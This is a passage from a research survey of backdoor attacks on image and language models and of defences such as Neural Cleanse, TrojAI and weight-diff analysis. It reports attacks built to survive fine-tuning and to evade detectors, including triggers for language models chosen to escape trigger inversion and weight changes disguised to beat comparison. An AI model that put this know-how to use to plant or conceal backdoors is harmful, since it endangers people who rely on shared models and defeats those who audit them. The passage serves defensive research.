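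Fine-Pruning began to reduce the attack's success only after removing 25% of the neurons, and clean accuracy eventually fell below 11.5%. Blurring every input image was less destructive, but bringing the success rate under 20% reduced accuracy to below 65%.

The fourth defence was to retrain more of the teacher than its publisher recommends. With the backdoor in layer 14, training any earlier layer cut the success rate to 0%. But retraining more layers on the same limited data lowered the student's accuracy, and users don't know which layer the attacker chose. Yao and colleagues suggest that a user could run the attack on the downloaded model to find the earliest layer where it works, and then retrain from there, though this is a lot of work for someone who downloaded a model to save effort.

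### Backdoors in models that keep changing

Members of the lab later asked what happens to backdoors when a model's owner keeps updating it. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) studied three attacks that poison training data (BadNets, Blend and WaNet), but did not test latent backdoors. The attacker could poison the data only once, and the owner then fine-tuned the model on new, clean images.

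To simulate data that changes over time, the group rotated handwritten digits by another 4° before each update and gradually shifted the colours of CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of objects. Without updates, a digit model's accuracy would have dropped from 99% to 46% after 15 rounds. Updating kept accuracy steady, as all three backdoors gradually weakened. The group measured a backdoor's survival by counting the updates for which its success rate stayed above a threshold, normally 50%.

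They also proved a result for a simplified case in which the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere and has a single lowest point. If α is the poisoned share of the training data, fine-tuning on clean data brings the model within a distance ε of the clean one after

α · γ_p / (ε · (α · σ_p + (1 − α) · σ_b))

steps, where the constants γ_p, σ_p and σ_b describe how sharply the poisoned and clean losses curve. More poison means more steps, and a well-chosen, larger learning rate speeds up the forgetting. The losses of real neural networks are not convex, so the experiments are the better evidence. Even those used artificial changes to the images, and an attacker who can poison later updates as well keeps the backdoor alive for longer.

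Fine-tuning had looked like a poor defence in the Fine-Pruning tests, where the model was fixed and got little further training. Li and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning during ordinary maintenance can remove a simple backdoor if it goes on long enough, so an attacker has to plan for it.

### Attacks designed for fine-tuning

Several later groups did plan for it. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, compared their own new attack with four earlier ones, including the 2019 latent backdoor, on users who fine-tune every layer. The other three were as follows:

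- NeuBA ties a trigger to a chosen feature representation and, like the latent backdoor, relies on part of the model staying frozen. It aims for any wrong answer instead of one target label.
- Hibernated Backdoor (2022) makes training on clean images push the weights in the same direction as training on stamped ones.
- FAB, which Gloaguen and colleagues proposed for language models in 2025, optimises the weights so that fine-tuning will activate the backdoor. It assumes that the user's task resembles the original training.

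Jin and colleagues also mention BadEncoder (2022), an attack on encoders, pretrained networks that produce features for other models. They group it with attacks that survive fine-tuning but often leave the published model visibly compromised. They did not test it.

The main comparison used ResNet-50, a common image model, pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on RESISC, a set of aerial photographs in 45 classes. The target class was "parking lot". The table gives attack success rates.

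| Attack | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Latent backdoor (2019) | 1.27% | 2.26% |
| NeuBA | 97.81% | 7.46% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 6.96% | 12.30% |
| FAB | 97.25% | 22.40% |
| Poison-then-Hide | 0.01% | 87.05% |

The latent backdoor's score of 2.26% means the attack failed completely, because a model without a backdoor would score about 2.2%. The measure includes images that really show a parking lot, and the 45 classes are equally common. This result agrees with the 2019 finding that retraining the earlier layers removes the backdoor. NeuBA also failed completely. For NeuBA, any wrong answer counts as a success, and the fine-tuned model already misclassified 7.43% of clean images.

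FAB's result is harder to interpret. Its backdoor should have been inactive before fine-tuning, so the 97.25% in the first column suggests that the method did not carry over well to images. The comparison provides little evidence of how well FAB works on language models.

In *Dormant Backdoor*, another 2026 paper, Li, Wang and colleagues report an attack that needs no knowledge of the user's data. The attacker simulates fine-tuning on ImageNet and optimises the weights and trigger for the resulting model. On CLIP models and five image collections, the attack's success rate rose from under 1% before fine-tuning to over 99% afterwards. Most of these tests used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Full fine-tuning gave 96.5% in one test, where the attacker had images from the same collection as the user, but of different classes. The attack evaded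 Neural Cleanse and six other defences. Li, Wang and colleagues say this is because the backdoor is inactive until the user fine-tunes the model, so the result doesn't show that a scan after fine-tuning would miss it. Jin and colleagues did not include this attack, and no direct comparison shows which of the two survives fine-tuning better.

### Poison-then-Hide and its limits

Poison-then-Hide assumes that the attacker has no access to the user's data or training, but can guess the kind of task and the target class well enough to collect similar images. The attacker designs a trigger that works on several simulated fine-tuned models, trains the published model on both the backdoor and the user's likely task, and then suppresses the backdoor before release. Jin and colleagues found that models that had learned the ordinary task better before release kept more of the backdoor after fine-tuning.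 They suggest that the backdoor in these models shares features with the task, which makes fine-tuning less likely to erase it. The trigger's design also mattered, since a trigger made by the 2019 method lost most of its effect.

Success rates varied with the model and the data, and were 60.41% for CLIP on RESISC and 54.10% for a smaller model on photographs of house numbers. When the attacker prepared with RESISC but the user fine-tuned on a different set of aerial photographs, 87.46% of stamped images from other classes switched to "parking lot", compared with 17.93% for FAB, the next best.

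The attack failed when the attacker's data differed more from the user's. A backdoor prepared with images of house numbers changed the classification of only 0.04% of images in a model fine-tuned on handwritten digits, even though the ten classes were the same. The backdoor also disappeared when the user's training data included all the images the attacker had poisoned, with their correct labels.

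Jin and colleagues then tried seven defences. Neural Cleanse flagged none of ten clean models, none of five infected models before fine-tuning and one of five afterwards. Even in that one, the true target was not among the five most suspicious classes. This is partly because the trigger is a faint change across the whole image, while Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that covers few pixels. DECREE, a similar method that inspects an encoder's features and needs no labels, flagged none of the infected models.

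Most repairs did not last. Fine-Pruning reduced the attack's success rate in the fine-tuned models to 20.13%, but accuracy fell to 61.69%, and the training that restored accuracy also raised the success rate to 47.63%. MIMIC, which retrains a suspect encoder to imitate a clean one, reduced the success rate to below 4%, but in the worst case it rose to 47.49% after more fine-tuning on clean images. With MARTINI, which reconstructs triggers and trains the model to resist them, the success rate was still 81.50% after fine-tuning. DeDe, an input filter, rejected 79% to 89% of clean images.

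The exception was CLIP-Inspector, which uses trigger inversion like Neural Cleanse but was built for CLIP. It flagged all five infected CLIP models. Repairing with the reversed trigger then cut the attack's success rate to 2.15%, about what a clean model would score, and left accuracy at 95.07%. But the method works only on CLIP, and the test included no clean CLIP models, so it could not measure false alarms.

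## Attacks on Neural Cleanse and the methods built on it, 2019 to 2026

Neural Cleanse searches for a small, fixed pattern that sends more than 99% of clean images to one label. An attacker can change any of these properties of a backdoor to try to evade the search. Later research also showed that the search can find patterns nobody planted.

### Triggers that the search misses

Wang and colleagues had already found a limit on the size of trigger that Neural Cleanse can detect. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin found the same limit in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), using an attack that edits a finished model's weights directly instead of training on poisoned images. When the trigger was a checkerboard larger than 12 by 12 pixels, or about 18% of the image, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor at most 10% of the time, while the trigger worked more than 98% of the time.

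Hong and colleagues also found a way to evade detection with a smaller trigger. When they lowered the attack success rate of an 8-by-8 trigger to 93%, the detection rate fell to zero. To meet the 99% requirement, the search probably had to add pixels until its pattern also worked on images that the real trigger missed, so the infected label's mask was no longer unusually small. A 7% failure rate matters little to an attacker who needs to fool a camera only once. With a 4-by-4 trigger, however, evading detection reduced the attack's success by 46%.

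Neural Cleanse also often misses backdoors that work on only some inputs, such as source-specific ones. In *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023) instead made the backdoor depend on an ordinary feature that images of any class can have, such as rain. In one traffic sign model, a white square changed the label of 99.2% of signs in the rain but only 0.6% of the others. Neural Cleanse missed all 20 models tested, with average anomaly indices between 1.55 and 1.72, although a white square is the kind of trigger it was built to find. Running the search on rainy images alone might expose the backdoor, but the defender would first have to guess the feature.

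Other attacks avoided visible patches. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) hid a trigger in the lowest-order bits of the pixel values, where people cannot see the change, and argued that such triggers defeat Neural Cleanse. WaNet warps the whole image slightly, so the change to each pixel depends on the picture, and no single mask and pattern can reproduce the trigger exactly.

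A search for a fixed pattern can still pick up signs of a backdoor whose trigger is not a fixed pattern. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) tested an improved version of Neural Cleanse on six attacks. They measured how often it would rank a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. For a trigger made of natural-looking reflections, it scored 70% on CIFAR10 and 100% on ImageNet. They suggest that poisoning makes it easier to push images into the target class with many kinds of change, including a fixed pattern. For WaNet, which uses warping as its trigger, the scores were 65% and 63%, but this was a poor test of warping because the trigger worked on less than 30% of images.

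A user can also miss a backdoor by scanning the model too early. A latent backdoor has no target label until someone adapts the teacher model. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), Ma, Qiu and colleagues achieved a similar delay without further training. Phones and small devices often run models whose weights a standard tool has rounded from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers. The group trained models in which the trigger does nothing until this rounding. Neural Cleanse found no backdoor in the original models, but after conversion the trigger worked close to 100% of the time. Google's TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that changes to its tool could not prevent the attack, because the weakness lies in rounding itself. Adding random noise to the weights before conversion did remove the backdoor.

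### Patterns that nobody planted

Neural Cleanse relies on planted triggers being much smaller than the patterns that work for other labels. This does not always hold, because many clean models are vulnerable to universal perturbations, which work on most images even though nobody planted them. In one of Lukas and Kerschbaum's CIFAR10 models, the reverse-engineered trigger for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane, but the attacker had planted no such trigger.

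Such patterns can cause false alarms and can also hide real backdoors, because the search may settle on a natural pattern and never reach the planted one. To tell natural patterns from planted ones, Lukas and Kerschbaum first repair a copy of the suspect model with a small set of trusted images, then search for a pattern that fools the original but not the repaired copy. The two models should share most natural weaknesses, so a pattern that fools only the original is more likely to be a planted trigger. This version detected patch triggers better than Neural Cleanse at every level of poisoning they tried.

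The mismatch between reversed and real triggers also weakens repair. Unlearning had worked well in the 2019 experiments, but Lukas and Kerschbaum tested repair under stricter limits. The defender had trusted images amounting to 5% of the training set and could lose at most two percentage points of accuracy. After repair with Neural Cleanse, a BadNets trigger still worked on 10% of images in a CIFAR10 model and 62% in an ImageNet model. They found that the method often detected backdoors in larger models but failed to reconstruct the trigger well enough to remove them.

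SAND Lab's honeypot paper, *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2020), uses planted shortcuts as a defence. As Li and colleagues describe it, the defender plants a "trapdoor" in the model by much the same method as BadNets. An attacker who later runs an optimiser to find adversarial examples tends to find this shortcut, which the defender already knows and can watch for. This reverses the roles in Neural Cleanse, where the defender runs the optimiser.

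### An independent comparison

Most of these papers used their own models and triggers to test one attack against a few defences. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, built a common platform for eight attacks and 14 defences and trained ten models for each attack and setting. The table shows four of the attacks. The anomaly index is the average for the true target label. Overlap is the number of pixels that the original and reversed masks share, divided by the number in either mask. The last two columns come from a separate test with a fainter trigger, in which the user fine-tuned every layer.

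| Attack | Anomaly index | Mask overlap | Success before fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.08 | 0.55 | 72.4% | 30.4% |
| Trojan Attack | 2.69 | 0.70 | 91.5% | 27.1% |
| Latent backdoor | 2.12 | 0.21 | 100% | 95.3% |
| IMC | 1.66 | 0.13 | 100% | 88.7% |

Yao and colleagues did not report an anomaly index for an active latent backdoor. Here the average index was just above the cut-off of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.20, so the method probably flagged most of the models but missed some. The low overlap agrees with the 2019 finding that the reversed trigger looked little like the real one.

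The latent backdoor's survival is more surprising, since retraining the earlier layers had removed it in 2019. But in this test the published model and the user's model learned from the same data set, so fine-tuning was unlikely to change the features that the backdoor relied on very much. When Pang and colleagues moved the attack from ImageNet to CIFAR10, its success rate fell to 10%, chance level for ten classes, while BadNets still succeeded 77% of the time. They suggest that stronger attacks fit their triggers too closely to the original data.

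The latent backdoor also resisted Fine-Pruning, which lowered its success rate by 27.6 percentage points, compared with 82.9 for BadNets. But a filter can detect a strong trigger when someone uses it. STRIP blends each incoming image with clean ones and checks whether the model's output stays the same, as it tends to when a trigger dominates the image. At a setting that rejected 5% of clean images, STRIP caught 91% of images with the latent backdoor's trigger and only 7% of those with the BadNets trigger.

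IMC evaded Neural Cleanse on average by adjusting the trigger and the model's weights together. Another attack, which adds a small trigger detector to an unmodified network, had an anomaly index of only 0.04. Trigger inversion misses this backdoor, but a user could notice the added detector by comparing the network's structure with its specification.

### The TrojAI programme

Pang and colleagues told readers which attacks they had used. TrojAI, the US intelligence community's research programme, kept that information from the teams it tested, which put them closer to the position of a real defender. Research teams submitted detectors, and separate evaluation teams ran them on hidden collections of clean and infected models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a public leaderboard, and the programme released data sets for outside researchers. Petrowitsch, Connors and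 Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that some of TrojAI's clean models had seen the trigger in training with the correct labels. A detector therefore could not succeed simply by detecting that a model recognised the trigger.

Like Neural Cleanse, the programme focused on inspecting models after training. A second phase, added in 2022, covered more kinds of AI and included removing backdoors as well as detecting them.

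In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues compare two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. It was fast and worked best on small models when the defender had other models to compare, but the signs of a backdoor became too faint in large, complex ones. Trigger inversion took far more computation, but they call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew. This strongly supports the idea behind Neural Cleanse, but not the 2019 version, because the teams developed their own forms of trigger inversion and had to rework them substantially for each new kind of model.

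According to the report, the programme's methods could weaken a detected backdoor, but defenders could not be certain they had removed it completely without damaging the model. Reese and colleagues also found that models often develop "natural Trojans" by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker may also be able to exploit. A false alarm about a planted backdoor can therefore still reveal a weakness worth fixing.

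### Backdoors in language models

Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, which they describe as a security crisis. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete because there are too many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

Two steps of Neural Cleanse fail on text. The first is the search for a trigger, in which the optimiser fades pixels in or out gradually. A language model's input consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Trying every phrase is impractical because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than three quadrillion three-token triggers. The second is testing each label in turn. A chatbot can produce almost any text, so there is no list of targets to test.

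PICCOLO (2022) avoids the first problem by searching among embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent tokens. An optimiser can change these numbers gradually. BAIT addresses the second problem. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it recovers the output that the attacker wants without first finding the trigger.

In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) return to trigger inversion, but only for language models that choose from a fixed set of one-token answers. They point out that ordinary words can act like natural triggers. Adding "magnificent" to a bad film review pushes any model towards "positive", with or without a backdoor. For each possible target answer t, the method looks for a phrase z that minimises

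J_t(z) = M_t(z) + λ · C_t(z)

To compute M_t(z), the method adds z to clean texts whose correct answer is not t. M_t(z) is the average probability of the correct answer minus that of t, so a low value means that z pushes the model towards t. C_t(z) measures whether z does this by making the text resemble real examples of t. It uses the cosine similarity between the change that adding z causes in the model's feature representation and the change needed to get from the original text to a real example of t. The similarity is high when the two changes point in the same direction. The weight λ sets how heavily the method penalises phrases for which this similarity is high.

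For one film review model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the group's ranking of single tokens by M_t alone put "Effective" first and "seriously" 830th. With the penalty, "seriously" rose to second and "Effective" dropped to 2,354th.

The group then tested a discrete version of the method, which builds phrases from real tokens, and a continuous version, which searches among embeddings. The results below count a detection only if the method identified the right target answer.

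| Method | Infected Qwen3-4B models found (7 topics) | Clean models flagged | Infected Flan-T5-small models found (2 sentiments) | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO, discrete | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 |
| CSO, continuous | 35 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 71 of 80 | 1 of 10 |
| PICCOLO | 1 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 54 of 80 | 0 of 10 |

The two-sentiment result matters because Neural Cleanse's anomaly index cannot flag either label in a two-class model. With so few labels, Li and colleagues use a fixed threshold instead of comparing the labels with each other. The discrete version also recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens in the 20 Qwen3-4B models with the three-token trigger. But it took 1,400 minutes to scan a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, while the continuous version took 20 minutes.

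An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that it discourages. Both versions missed all ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent". The drawback for the attacker was that other words of praise also set off the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%. A filter that removes out-of-place words also caught the trigger. Li and colleagues leave open-ended answers to future work.

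### Reading the changes in the weights

When the original version of a fine-tuned language model is public, a defender can compare the two sets of weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does this without running the suspect model, by measuring how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each token in the vocabulary. Ranking tokens by this change alone is of little use, because even the rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlated at 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's change with the usual range for that token in a few clean fine-tunes.

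For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the method ranked a token from the trigger first. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. A defender could then test phrases containing that word.

Khilar also built two attacks that beat the method. One left more of the early layers unchanged and then disguised this with other changes to the weights. It reduced recovery to 0 of 16, although some versions also destroyed the backdoor. The other penalised the detector's score during training. The trigger still worked every time and clean accuracy did not change, but the method no longer ranked a trigger token first. When Khilar restored the weights the method reads to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time, so those weights seem to carry a trace of the backdoor but not to be what makes it work.

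Petrowitsch and colleagues mostly looked for the hidden behaviour instead of the trigger. They took the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed Qwen3.5-4B and translated them into lists of tokens. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, for example, "whale" should appear near the top. Their best method put a word naming the backdoor among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Because the defender does not have to search for the trigger, this could help even when the trigger is a topic, one of the cases that worried Reese and colleagues. But a real defender would have to recognise the suspicious words without knowing in advance what to look for, as the experimenters did.

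A second test, which looked for triggers, often ranked the real one first or second, but ranked it just as high in control models trained on the same phrase with normal answers. The weights could show that a model had learned to recognise a phrase, but not that it had a backdoor. An attacker could also evade the weight comparisons by rearranging the model's internal units. Methods that compare the model's behaviour with the original's on ordinary text withstood this, but failed when the attacker trained the model to behave like the original on clean inputs, so no single method resisted both evasions.

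These results make the programme's judgement seem too sweeping for small models with short triggers and a publicly available original version. They are weaker evidence about the largest models. Khilar cites work in which a related weight-based classifier scored perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance. Searching for triggers by running the model has also had mixed results. In one public challenge, gradient-based methods recovered triggers about as well as random guessing, while a newer method detected 36 of 41 backdoored language models with no false alarms.

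### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can build certain networks with backdoors that no efficient procedure can detect, even with full access to the weights. Trigger inversion must also fail on these networks, because finding the trigger would reveal the backdoor.

The proof covers simple two-layer networks whose first-layer weights are supposed to be random. The attacker instead chooses weights that contain the backdoor but look random. Telling them apart from truly random weights would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any efficient algorithm. The result depends on that belief being correct and on the attacker constructing the weights. Khilar notes that later work extends similar results to the kinds of image models people use.

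In most of the attacks that Neural Cleanse faced in 2019, by contrast, the attacker planted the backdoor by training on poisoned data. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that such backdoors cannot be hidden in the same way. The network has to learn the rule that recognises the trigger, so a rule that is too hard to learn cannot be planted this way, and one that can be learned should also be recoverable from the weights. This offers no protection against an attacker who edits the weights by hand, as Hong and colleagues did. They compare searching for arbitrary backdoors in a network to searching for malicious code in a compiled program, which no automatic tool can do in general. They suggest instead requiring the supplier to prove cryptographically that it trained the model as agreed, but acknowledge that nobody can yet do this efficiently.
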